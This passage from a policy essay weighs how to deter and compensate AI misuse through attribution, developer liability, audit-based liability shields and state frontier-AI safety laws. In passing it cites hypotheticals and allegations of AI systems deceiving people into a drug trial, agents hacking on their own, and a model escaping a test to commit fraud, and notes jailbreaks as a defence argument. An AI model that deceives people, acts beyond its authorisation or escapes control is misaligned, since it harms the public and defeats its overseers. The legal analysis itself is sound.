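| Registered identities for AI agents | Tying the act to a person | Academic proposal |
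| Provenance marks | Noticing, tying the act to a person | Law in the EU, California and China |
| Sharing between AI companies | Noticing | Voluntary company practice |
| More investigators | Tying the act to a person, conviction | Budget decision |
| Budapest Convention | Reach | In force |
| Second Additional Protocol | Reach | One ratification short after Costa Rica's |
| UN convention | Reach | Not in force; 3 of 40 ratifications |

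### When better attribution backfires

Better attribution does not always strengthen deterrence. Baliga and colleagues show this with a mathematical model in which one defender faces several possible attackers, at most one of whom gets a chance to attack. The defender sees some evidence, such as the servers an attack came from or the style of its code, and then decides whom to punish. The defender gains from punishing the guilty party but loses from punishing an innocent one, so it acts only when sure enough.

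The defender can miss an attack, see one that never happened, or blame the wrong party. In 1998 US officials at first blamed Iraq for intrusions into military computers and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

In the model, an attacker compares what he would gain with the extra punishment he risks:

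chance of punishment if he attacks − chance of punishment if he does not

Someone who expects blame anyway has less reason to hold back. Suspicion also links potential attackers to each other. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects him more and everybody else less, so the others attack more too. Baliga and colleagues give the example of the 2018 Winter Olympics, where, according to US authorities, Russian military hackers attacked the opening ceremony using network addresses from North Korea, which was already an obvious suspect.

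Improving evidence that was already good enough to act on can weaken deterrence. In one example, North Korea is the only suspect, and the defender punishes only if it is at least 50 percent sure that North Korea attacked. Suspicious traffic from North Korean servers appears 75 percent of the time when North Korea attacks and 25 percent of the time when it does not. North Korea's gain from an attack is a third as large as its loss from punishment. In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour, North Korea attacks a quarter of the time, and the defender punishes two-thirds of the time after seeing the traffic.

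Suppose analysts learn to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and find it in a quarter of its attacks. When they see the traffic without the code, they are less sure than before that the attack is real, because a real attack might have included it. They now punish only a third of the time in such cases, and North Korea attacks a third of the time instead of a quarter. One benefit is that when North Korea has done nothing, its chance of being punished falls from one in six to one in twelve.

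Similarly, if verified accounts and provenance marks became common, jurors might expect them in every case and acquit a defendant when the prosecution had only older kinds of evidence, even though that evidence would be as strong as before.

The other danger is detecting more attacks without being able to tell who is behind them. In another example, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only if it is more than 75 percent sure of the culprit. At first Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks but never mistakes one for a Saudi attack. Israel attacks in 80 percent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia in half. Then Iran begins to detect every Israeli attack, but a third of them look Saudi. Iran is no longer sure enough that attacks that look Saudi are Saudi, so it stops retaliating for them. Saudi Arabia then attacks at every opportunity. Some of its attacks look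 Israeli, so Iran also becomes too unsure about attacks that look Israeli and stops retaliating altogether. Israel then attacks at every opportunity too.

If criminals passed many identity checks with stolen documents, more cases would have a named suspect, but that person would often be a victim of identity theft. Prosecutors and jurors might then distrust account records, including those that identified the right person. A provider that checks documents carelessly could therefore do more harm than one that does not check them.

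Baliga and colleagues also identify changes that always improve deterrence. These include reducing false alarms, and detecting more attacks when the new evidence points only to the guilty or when identification stays as accurate as before. Logs that reliably connect an act to a real customer are changes of this kind, and so is better fraud reporting if the new cases are as easy to solve as the old ones.

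The model fits governments better than it fits police investigating fraud. The defender in the model knows the possible attackers and how aggressive each is likely to be, while police looking for an anonymous fraudster may have no suspects. Courts also generally stop prosecutors from arguing that a defendant's bad character shows he committed the crime, which makes it harder for an offender to hide behind someone with a worse reputation. The two examples show that backfiring is possible but not that it is common. They are a reason to judge an identification measure by how often it names the right person, as well as by how many names it produces.

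Two other results bear on how police use what they learn. Giving the defender the option of a milder punishment can weaken deterrence, because the defender will be tempted to use it in doubtful cases that would once have brought the severe one. If police start treating an account ban as the end of a case, a fraudster who used to risk prison will risk only losing his account. The defender also does better by committing in advance to punish more often when the evidence is clear, and by concentrating on the attackers who are easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive. For AI misuse, that would mean a public policy of pursuing amateurs who leave good evidence.

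### What lawful users would lose

Most people who show identification to use an AI system will never misuse it. Suppose a service has 100 million users and one in 10,000 is an offender. Checking everyone means collecting documents from 99.99 million innocent people to learn the names of at most 10,000 offenders. If there were a 1 percent chance each year of a leak exposing every document, the expected number of people exposed would be a million a year. Criminals could then use the stolen documents to pass other companies' checks.

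Some lawful users have good reasons to stay anonymous. Someone may want to ask a chatbot about an addiction or about leaving a violent partner, and an employee may want help writing a complaint about their employer. People without identity documents would lose access. Others might stop asking sensitive questions if they knew the company stored their conversations with their names.

Governments could also use cross-border evidence powers against their critics. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea have signed the UN cybercrime convention, and governments are already discussing a supplementary protocol before the convention has taken effect. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that China has proposed criminalising the intentional use of AI to spread false information, and that Russia wants wider powers for electronic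 surveillance and undercover work online. The EU, Norway, the United Kingdom and New Zealand want proof of a gap in existing law before adding offences. Under the Chinese proposal, a request to identify the maker of an AI video might concern a fraudster or someone who mocked an official.

Companies and legislators can reduce these drawbacks without giving up on identification. In Arbel and colleagues' scheme, a shop would see only that an agent had a valid credential, much as it can accept a credit card without knowing who holds it. The owner's name would stay private unless investigators obtained it through legal process. Arbel and colleagues also suggest that a lighter version could cover only high-risk fields such as finance, health care and critical infrastructure.

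AI providers could likewise ask for identification only from people who want to clone voices or use advanced hacking tools. If 1 percent of the service's 100 million users wanted these features, and half of the offenders were among them, the company would check one million people. One in 200 of them would be an offender, compared with one in 10,000 among all users. The other half of the offenders would be as hard to identify as they are now, and some of those who faced the check would move to a tool without one.

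## Third view: liability should fall on AI companies

People who hold the third view would make AI companies liable for fraud committed with their models when the police never identify the fraudster. A court can order a company to pay even if nobody ever finds the user.

This approach threatens the AI company with liability and leaves the threat to the fraudster unchanged. The company can test its models for dangerous abilities, refuse some requests, close suspicious accounts and keep better logs. Doing so makes the crime harder to commit, and sometimes easier to trace.

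### When to make someone a gatekeeper

The theory of gatekeeper liability comes from the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman. In *Gatekeepers* (1986), he was thinking of lawyers and accountants whose clients commit fraud. An auditor can refuse to sign a company's false accounts, which makes the fraud much harder to carry out.

Kraakman did not think gatekeeper liability always worked, and *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) lists his four conditions for it. The misconduct must be serious, and feasible penalties must fail to deter it. Gatekeepers must not already have enough reason to prevent it. They must be able to stop it reliably, even when wrongdoers would rather go elsewhere. And the law must be able to get them to detect it at reasonable cost.

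Organised AI fraud from abroad meets the first condition and probably the second, since victims of voice-cloning scams are rarely customers of the company whose tool cloned the voice. The third is doubtful, because if one provider turns a user away, the user can try a competitor or download an open-weight model. The fourth depends on the crime. A request to put a named woman's face on a naked body is easy to recognise as abusive, while a request for a polite email about an overdue invoice looks the same whether a bookkeeper or a fraudster sends it.

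Kraakman also distinguished the jobs a gatekeeper can do. A bouncer turns people away on simple grounds, as a provider does when it bans an account. A chaperone watches a client over a long relationship and influences what the client does. A whistleblower tells the authorities. Chaperoning is the most expensive, because the company has to understand what each user is doing. It also strains relations with honest customers, which Kraakman counted as a drawback of the whole approach.

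### Suing over someone else's crime

If the police had never found David Sanchez, the cryptocurrency organisers who sent him $260,000 could still have sued the company whose software cloned the streamer's voice. A US court could have heard the case without a special statute, because negligence law applies to everyone by default. But the organisers would have faced several obstacles.

The organisers would first have to show that the company owed them a duty. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain that everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, but only narrower duties about other kinds of loss. The organisers lost only money, and in many states a stranger cannot recover purely financial losses in negligence. So fraud, a very common form of AI misuse, gives victims one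 of the weakest claims.

Someone wounded by a gunman does not have that problem but may face another, because US law generally imposes no duty to protect strangers from a third person's crimes. OpenAI relies partly on this rule in litigation over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. A survivor has sued the company and more than a dozen affiliates (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit by a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack, arguing that it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The lawyer Gary Rinkerman lists a possible duty to identify likely misuse among the core unsettled issues in such cases (*New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative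 AI Developers and Providers*).

A plaintiff who establishes a duty must then prove breach, meaning that the company took less than reasonable care. Under one common test, a company breaches its duty if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Courts also look at what the rest of the industry does. Krook thinks red-teaming (paying people to attack a model before release) and outside audits are already becoming a baseline, which helps plaintiffs suing a company that skipped them and helps a company that did them defend itself.

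To establish causation, the plaintiff must then prove that the harm would not have happened without the company's breach. If the fraudster could have made the same recording with a rival's software, the company will argue that its carelessness made no difference. The plaintiff must also prove that the breach and the harm are closely enough linked for the law to hold the company liable. The company can argue that the user's crime was an intervening cause that broke the chain of causation.

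Third-party misuse used to be a stronger defense against liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues report that the modern trend is to let it block liability only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. The reasoning is that if a precaution exists to stop criminals, a company that left it out can hardly call the crime unforeseeable. AI companies have published many warnings about misuse of their own models, which makes it harder for them to use this defense. Even so, judges can interpret foreseeability broadly or narrowly, and some have shielded gun manufacturers from liability for predictable crimes.

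Developers are harder to hold liable when a user defeats a model's safeguards, or "jailbreaks" it, because they may argue that the user broke the chain of causation. Krook would allow this defence only when the jailbreak was sophisticated, since otherwise a company could install a weak safeguard and blame whoever got past it.

Plaintiffs can also claim that the product was defectively designed. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that a manufacturer's duty already includes designing against reasonably foreseeable misuse. This route is less strict than it sounds. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, explains that since 1998 the American Law Institute's influential guidance to judges has called for weighing a design's risks against its usefulness, much as in a negligence case. Courts have also usually declined to treat pure software as a product. That is changing, and Ball cites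 a suit against Snap over a filter that displayed how fast its user was driving. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let design claims over a teenager's suicide go ahead against Character.AI, a chatbot company. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided those claims.

A company may also invoke Section 230, a 1996 statute that protects online services from liability for what other people post. Zittrain describes two defamation cases that led to it. In 1991 a court cleared CompuServe because it considered the service a passive conduit, and in 1995 another court treated Prodigy as a publisher because Prodigy screened its message boards. Section 230 removed that penalty for screening. The statute fits AI models awkwardly because they produce the text themselves. A company can reply that the user asked for the text, and that argument is stronger when the user dictated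 a threat word for word than when the chatbot suggested a target. Ball points out that the statute does not protect software in general.

Free speech is the remaining defence. In the litigation over the Florida State shooting, a widow has told the court that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

### Negligence or strict liability

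Gabriel Weil, a US law professor, wants AI developers to be strictly liable, meaning liable even if they breached no duty. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he argues that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them, and that the simplest remedy is to make them pay. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, which already carry strict liability.

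The two rules reward different precautions. A hypothetical voice-cloning service earns $5 million a year, while fraudsters use it to steal $10 million. The company could spend $1 million making customers prove that the speaker consents, which would prevent $4 million of the fraud. It could also spend $2 million developing a new detector for scam scripts, which would prevent another $3 million.

If other companies already check for consent, a court would probably call it negligent not to. But nobody has built the detector, so a victim would struggle to prove that reasonable care required it. So under negligence the company buys only the consent check, keeps $4 million in profit and leaves victims to bear $6 million in losses. Under strict liability it pays for all the fraud, which makes both measures worth buying. Weil's main point is that companies that pay for whatever harm remains have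 a reason to look for precautions that no court or regulator has thought of.

Even with both measures, strict liability leaves the company paying $3 million for precautions and $3 million to victims, which is more than it earns, so it will raise its prices or close. That is a good result if the service is worth less than the damage it does, but a bad one if its lawful users, such as people who have lost their voices to illness, get much more from it than they pay. Weil argues that governments should subsidise the benefits directly instead of exempting companies from liability for the harm.

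Ball is more worried. He credits the growth of American software partly to its freedom from lawsuits, and notes that software companies have mostly passed the risk to their customers by contract. He sketches a system in which AI agents negotiate such contracts case by case and include terms for compensating bystanders. But someone defrauded with a cloned voice would not be a party to the contract, so her compensation would depend on what the provider and the fraudster had agreed. Zittrain cites a related objection from Assaf Hamdani, another legal scholar, that strict liability would make online gatekeepers too cautious. A provider that pays for every crime, but earns only a small share of the value honest users get, will turn away many of them to exclude one criminal.

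#### Harm larger than the company

Both rules deter less when the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Weil gives the example of a 0.2 percent risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected harm of $2 billion. A company with $50 billion in assets can lose only that much, so its shareholders' expected loss is $100 million.

Suppose an $80 million safeguard would halve the risk, preventing $1 billion of expected harm. Under strict liability, it would reduce the company's expected liability only from $100 million to $50 million, so the company would not buy it. Under negligence, the company would avoid the full $100 million by taking reasonable care, so it would buy the safeguard. Negligence can therefore lose its usual disadvantage and deter the largest harms better than strict liability, as long as the court can tell what reasonable care was.

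Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses. His example concerns a model's own misbehaviour. An AI system deceives people into joining a drug trial, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. If deploying the system also carried that 0.2 percent risk, the court would add $20 million for each victim, or $2 billion in all. The same reasoning could apply if an attacker used a chatbot to make a poison that hurt ten people and could have killed thousands.

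The extra award is 200 times the compensation, far above the single-digit ratio the Supreme Court has told lower courts to respect. Weil concedes this, and also that current doctrine reserves punitive damages for malice or recklessness. He thinks legislatures could change the rules, and could also require insurance that grows with a model's dangerous abilities, so that a developer would have to persuade an underwriter to cover the model before release. He admits that his scheme depends on smaller accidents happening first, because a catastrophe that came without warning would leave no earlier near miss to punish.

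van der Merwe and colleagues give liability a smaller role. They think regulation should do most of the work, because tort law is slow, settles most disputes before a judge rules, and cannot frighten a company with a debt larger than its assets. Weil replies that regulators have to estimate the same risks, and earlier, before anything has gone wrong.

### What the law provides in late 2026

The largest change is in Europe, where EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write a new Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and will cover products that reach the market after that date. An injured person must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but need not prove fault.

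Its rule on third parties matters most for misuse. If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the third party's role does not reduce the company's liability, though the company can try to recover the compensation from the criminal.

The victim still has to show a defect. Under the directive, safety depends on what the public is entitled to expect, taking account of reasonably foreseeable use. Under its preamble, such use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as lapses of concentration or the behaviour of children. A court could read this to cover an AI system that readily gives instructions for making a bomb, though the text was not written for such cases. The directive also excludes free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

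Compensation covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover money that a victim sends to a fraudster. A woman whose ex-partner made sexual deepfakes of her could claim if they caused a diagnosable illness, but not for humiliation alone.

A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people suing under ordinary fault rules. In some cases it would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had led to what the AI system did. The European Commission proposed it in 2022. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

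U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, which would class AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over them. Congress has not passed it. Since then, a House Democrat has circulated a draft that would make it easier to sue developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has published a framework on catastrophic risks (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) calls for a legal duty of care on chatbot companies. Other bills would shield developers who follow safety rules.

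State governments have sued OpenAI without waiting for Congress. Florida sued in June 2026. On 14 October, eight more states filed separate suits that share lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*), and Texas sued nine days later (Klibanoff 2026, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*). A federal judge has sent Florida's case back to state court, according to Dickerson (2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

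The eight suits accuse OpenAI of helping people plan violence, but they also cover medical advice, delusions, children's data and AI agents that hacked on their own. The main charge, as Bernard and Hendrix describe it, is that the company falsely claimed its products were safe. This lets the states avoid most of the obstacles that face a private victim. A false safety claim can break consumer protection law whether or not a particular user went on to commit a crime, so the states don't have to prove that OpenAI caused a crime that someone else chose to commit. However, a company could comply with such a law by promising less about safety.

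OpenAI says that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. The states recently succeeded against Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement and stronger child-safety measures after nearly every state had brought claims over social media (Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026)). That case was about the effect of Meta's own products on their users, so it is weaker evidence of what a court would do about a crime that a stranger commits with a company's product.

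### What happened when banks had to pay

Payment fraud is the longest-running example of making a solvent company pay for an unknown person's crime. US law has limited credit cardholders' fraud losses to $50 since 1970.

In a 2006 article in *Science*, the security researchers Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore compared American banks with British ones, which for years could often refuse to refund customers who disputed cash withdrawals. British banks spent more on security but suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore argued that their staff became careless because they knew complaints would not be taken seriously. A comparison of two countries cannot rule out other causes, but this one fits the theory.

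A later change shows that fraud can move to purchases that chip cards don't protect. From October 2015, the card networks made the bank or the shop, whichever had not adopted chip technology, pay for counterfeit card fraud. According to Federal Reserve figures, in-person card fraud fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while fraud on remote purchases rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion.

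Neither rule covers a victim who makes the payment herself, which is how most voice-cloning scams work. Britain closed much of this gap on 7 October 2024, when it began requiring payment firms to refund people tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, normally within five working days and up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, which gives the receiving bank a reason to look for criminals among its own customers. A bank can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent, unless the customer was vulnerable.

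The rule has clearly helped victims. In 2023 banks returned about 62 percent of the money lost to such scams. In the rule's first nine months they returned 88 percent of the losses it covered, according to the UK's Payment Systems Regulator. Its effect on the amount of fraud is less clear. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, counted 8 percent fewer cases in the first half of 2025 than a year earlier, but losses rose 12 percent to about £257 million. Cases had already been falling before the rule began, and many large banks had been refunding victims under a voluntary code since 2019. The figures suggest that banks stopped some of the smaller scams and that large ones, especially fake investments, kept growing.

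EU negotiators agreed in November 2025 to extend the idea beyond banks. Under their deal, an online platform that leaves up fraudulent content after someone has reported it will owe money to the bank that refunded the victim. AI providers could be made liable in a similar way, but they are harder to identify than banks. The victim knows which bank sent the money, and that bank has a record of which one received it, but a recording of a cloned voice comes with no similar record of which company's AI made it.

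### Which model was it?

van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of someone who loses her bank login to a thief who had help from an AI system. She may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose. The company is easy to find only after somebody has established that its model did the work.

This raises the problem of certainty again, this time for the company. Suppose that victims of the voice-cloning service can prove which software was used in one case out of ten. Under strict liability, $10 million of fraud then costs the company $1 million. The consent check would prevent $4 million of fraud but save the company only $400,000. Since the check costs $1 million, the company would not buy it. The check would save the company money only if victims could prove which software was used in more than a quarter of cases. Multiplying damages by ten would also make the check worth buying,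 and a large company, unlike a fraudster, could pay the larger sum. But plaintiffs would have to prove recklessness or worse to get multiplied damages.

A watermark or the provider's logs would help a victim identify which company's system was used. The EU's Product Liability Directive lets a court order a company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume the causal link when technical complexity makes proof too difficult and the victim has shown that the link is likely. But these rules apply only once the victim has a company to sue.

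Courts have occasionally let people sue without knowing whose product hurt them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women whose mothers had taken the drug DES in pregnancy could not tell which manufacturer had made the pills, and the California Supreme Court let them recover damages from each according to its share of the market. Few courts have extended this rule to other products. It would work badly for AI because models, unlike the pills, are not all alike. A company with strong safeguards would have to pay for crimes that users committed with a careless rival's model, so it would have little reason to keep the safeguards.

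This helps explain why the prominent suits over violence involve suspects whom the police have identified. After the Florida State shooting, the police had a suspect and so could look for the suspect's account. The same is true of the suits over the school shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada. Victims in such cases can be compensated, but the theory promised most for cases in which nobody finds the user, and in those cases the evidence about the model is usually missing too. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that strict liability serves victims better when records of the exchange between user and system are unavailable. Victims would not have to show who was careless, but they would still have to show whose system was used.

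Some suppliers are also harder to reach than OpenAI or Google. In 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that turn photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. Some defendants were companies in Estonia and Britain, and the city could not yet name others. Developers of open-weight models may be rich and well known, and Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists built a weapon with a modified version of its Llama model. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts typically do not impose strict liability for dangerous objects that have left the manufacturer's control. A victim would probably have to prove that releasing the model was negligent, and that the criminal would have failed without it despite having many other free models to choose from.

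## Fourth view: rely on safety rules and disruption

Suing an AI company and prosecuting a user both begin after the harm, and both fail unless somebody can work out who or what caused it. People who hold the fourth view would put most of the effort into earlier steps. A developer can test a model for dangerous abilities before release, an inspector can check its safeguards, and a provider can close a scam group's accounts without learning anyone's name.

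Money cannot reverse a death, and some other harms happen too fast for a court to help. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, give the examples of a cyberattack on critical infrastructure and a deepfake that spreads in the last days of an election campaign. They also note that a company pays for precautions in advance and usually passes the cost on to its customers, while a victim bears the loss first and then has to seek compensation. Seeking compensation is hardly worthwhile for small losses, so a voice-cloning scam that takes $400 each from 10,000 people does $4 million of damage and may never lead to a lawsuit. However, whoever writes a rule in advance has to predict the harm, and a rule for a tool with thousands of uses can easily forbid too much.

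People who favour prevention disagree about whether victims should still be able to sue developers. Some would protect developers who pass independent audits from suits over user misuse. Others want binding safety rules and would leave the right to sue as it is.

### A shield for developers who pass an audit

Ball sets out a detailed plan for a liability shield in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He compares AI to the telephone network and the power grid. Victims of phone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and suing a power company because a customer misused electricity would make no sense. Ball thinks the foreseeability test fails when the product is intelligence, because almost any human act is then foreseeable.

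The comparison with phone companies has a weak point, because a chatbot can write the fraudster's script and its provider can check each request before the model answers.

Ball also thinks courts are a poor place to set safety standards. Few cases get far enough to produce a precedent, and juries award very different sums for similar injuries. Plaintiffs go after the richest defendant, who may not be the most culpable. By his account, only about half of the money paid in tort cases (civil suits over injuries) reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the US government's programme for people injured by vaccines.

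Under his alternative, a state or federal legislature sets up a commission. The commission licenses private organisations to write safety and security standards for AI, after checking that they are technically and legally competent and independent of the industry. A developer that chooses to join picks one of these organisations, which certifies it if it meets the standards and audits it every year. In return, the developer gets a "safe harbour", which means nobody can sue it in tort over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.

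A developer would lose the shield if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if its certifier found that it no longer met the standards. If the commission revoked a certifier's licence for negligence, every developer that certifier had approved would also lose the shield at once, even if the developer had done nothing wrong. Ball wants several certifiers to compete, and this provision is meant to stop developers from all choosing the most lenient one, since each would then depend on the others' good behaviour.

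The shield would block some of today's lawsuits but not others. If OpenAI held a certificate, someone injured in a shooting that ChatGPT had allegedly helped to plan would probably have to prove gross negligence or worse. State governments could still accuse the company of lying about safety, because the shield leaves consumer protection law, civil rights law and other statutes in place. Developers would also stay liable for harm from their own use of a model, such as fraud by a model that escapes from a test.

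Ball is open to weaker versions of the shield. The full shield could apply only below some threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. Above it, protection could end, or courts could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the plaintiff proves otherwise. Legislators could also replace the full shield with this presumption for every claim, though Ball expects that some companies would then not bother to join.

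One problem with the bargain is that the shield is worth only as much to a developer as the lawsuits it blocks. A company that expects to pay $2 million a year over misuse won't spend $5 million on audits and extra safeguards to avoid it. A company that expects to pay $50 million will, but the lawsuits already gave it a strong reason to be careful. Ball would answer that lawsuits are a bad way to learn what being careful means, because juries with no expertise would decide it through whichever cases happened to reach them, while a certifier can tell developers beforehand.

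Ball's plan also does little for victims. The vaccine programme pays injured people from a public fund, but the plan includes no such payments. If an anonymous attacker used a certified developer's model to disable a hospital's computers, the injured patients would have nobody to collect from.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wants to limit developers' liability without the audits. It has a stake in the outcome because it invests in AI startups that victims might sue. In *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, the firm says its funds run for 10 to 20 years, so it would also lose if unsafe products turned the public against AI. It proposes that courts presume users liable for what they prompt a model to produce, unless the developer is clearly at fault, for instance because it designed the product for wrongdoing. It suggests that legislators consider caps on damages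 and a deadline for suits, counted from a product's release. It rejects audits and certification as "weak proxies for harm" that startups can afford less easily than big companies.

This approach relies almost entirely on punishing users. a16z accepts that this requires well-funded enforcement agencies, and says that liability rules would otherwise be "paper tigers". But funding alone will not bring a fraudster in Cambodia before a US court. If the police cannot find the user, presuming that the user is liable leaves the victim with nothing.

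### When rules work better than lawsuits

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell identified four things that decide whether liability or safety regulation works better.

The choice between liability and safety rules depends partly on who knows more about the danger. Liability has the advantage when companies understand their own risks and precautions better than officials do, because it makes them act on what they know. AI developers know their models far better than any regulator does. But a government may know more about some risks, such as which steps in making a pathogen are hardest or which groups are trying to make one, and it may not be willing to tell a company.

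Whether the company could pay for the harm also matters, because a developer that could not pay for a catastrophe like the one in Weil's example has too little reason to prevent it.

Shavell also asked how likely the company is to be sued. Victims may not sue if the harm is spread thinly across many people, appears years later or is hard to trace. Ordinary AI fraud fits this description. The hypothetical voice-cloning service had no financial reason to buy a $1 million consent check when only one victim in ten could prove which software the fraudster had used. A rule requiring every such service to check for consent would prevent the same $4 million of fraud even if no victim could identify the software.

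The last is the cost of running the system. Courts act only after something goes wrong, while inspectors have to check every company, including those that would never have caused harm. Inspection is cheap for the most powerful models because few companies make them, but it would be expensive for the many small apps that clone voices or alter photographs.

By these tests, the case for rules is strongest for catastrophic misuse, because the harm exceeds any company's assets and there are few companies to inspect. For everyday fraud, the tests conflict. Victims seldom sue, which favours rules, but regulators would have to police a large and changing market and might never think of the precautions a company could invent. Shavell concluded that society often needs both rules and liability.

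He also thought that obeying the rules generally should not protect a company from lawsuits. A protected company would have no reason to do more than the rules required, yet some companies pose unusual risks or could take useful precautions that no regulator had required. For example, a certified voice-cloning service would check for consent but would not spend $2 million on the new detector for scam scripts, since nobody could make it pay for the scams the detector would have caught.

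Ball partly answers Shavell's objection. He argues that competing certifiers could update their standards much faster than a legislature can amend a statute, so the minimum would keep rising. He also expects business customers to value certification, and thinks losing it could hurt a developer more than an ordinary fine. Whether this replaces the lost incentive depends on how strict the certifiers are, and developers choose their certifiers. The versions with a damage threshold or a rebuttable presumption answer the objection better because they leave some risk with the developer.

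### What California, New York and Illinois require

Three US states have passed safety laws for developers of the most powerful models. California passed the first, SB 53, in September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53*, 2025). New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, and Illinois passed its law in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). At the Illinois signing, Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, according to the Daily Herald.

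AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) places its main duties on companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, report serious incidents to the state, and not mislead the public about catastrophic risks.

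| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Safety plans and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Can victims sue under this law? | No | No | No |
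| Can they still sue under other laws? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These laws cover little everyday misuse. A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. An attack on a power grid by an AI agent left to work alone might be covered, but an attack in which a hacker directs the model at every step is not, even if it does $5 billion of damage. Scams and sexual deepfakes are also outside the definition.

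The laws also set no minimum level of safety. Each company decides in its own plan which AI abilities count as dangerous and what to do about them, and the state can penalise it for breaking its promises. A 2026 bill by Andrew Gounardes in the New York State Senate would require officials to write minimum standards by July 2028. The auditors required by the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will check whether a company has substantially complied with the law, including its own plan. They cannot have a financial interest in the company, and their fee cannot depend on the result. These rules guard against biased audits, but a company with a weak plan could still pass.

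The penalties are small for companies of this size, since $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's yearly revenue. Legislators began with larger sums. A California Assembly committee analysis lists a cut from a $10 million maximum among the changes to SB 53. In New York, a column in the New York Law Journal (2025) called the stakes "modest" and reported that Governor Kathy Hochul had pushed the figures down. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes her proposals as a complete rewrite of the bill lawmakers had passed. If a company could save $20 million by dropping a safeguard it had promised, even a $3 million penalty that it was certain to pay would not stop it.

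Lawsuits may therefore do more than the penalties to enforce the plans. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties in California and Illinois, and Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* confirms that New York gives victims no right to sue under its act. But all three states keep existing remedies. New York's clause, in Public.law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424*, preserves all "rights or remedies under existing law". Someone injured in an attack could bring an ordinary negligence suit and use the company's published plan as evidence that it knew what care required. None of the three states has adopted Ball's bargain, though Illinois requires the audits without offering the shield.

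#### Rules that arrive late

Technology may change faster than any rule. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk systems now start only in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the Act gives relatively little attention to malicious use of AI agents, which spread after it was drafted. Ball reports a similar problem with rules that apply above a set amount of training compute. Developers later learned to improve models with extra training after the main training run, and many of the thresholds did not cover the improved models.

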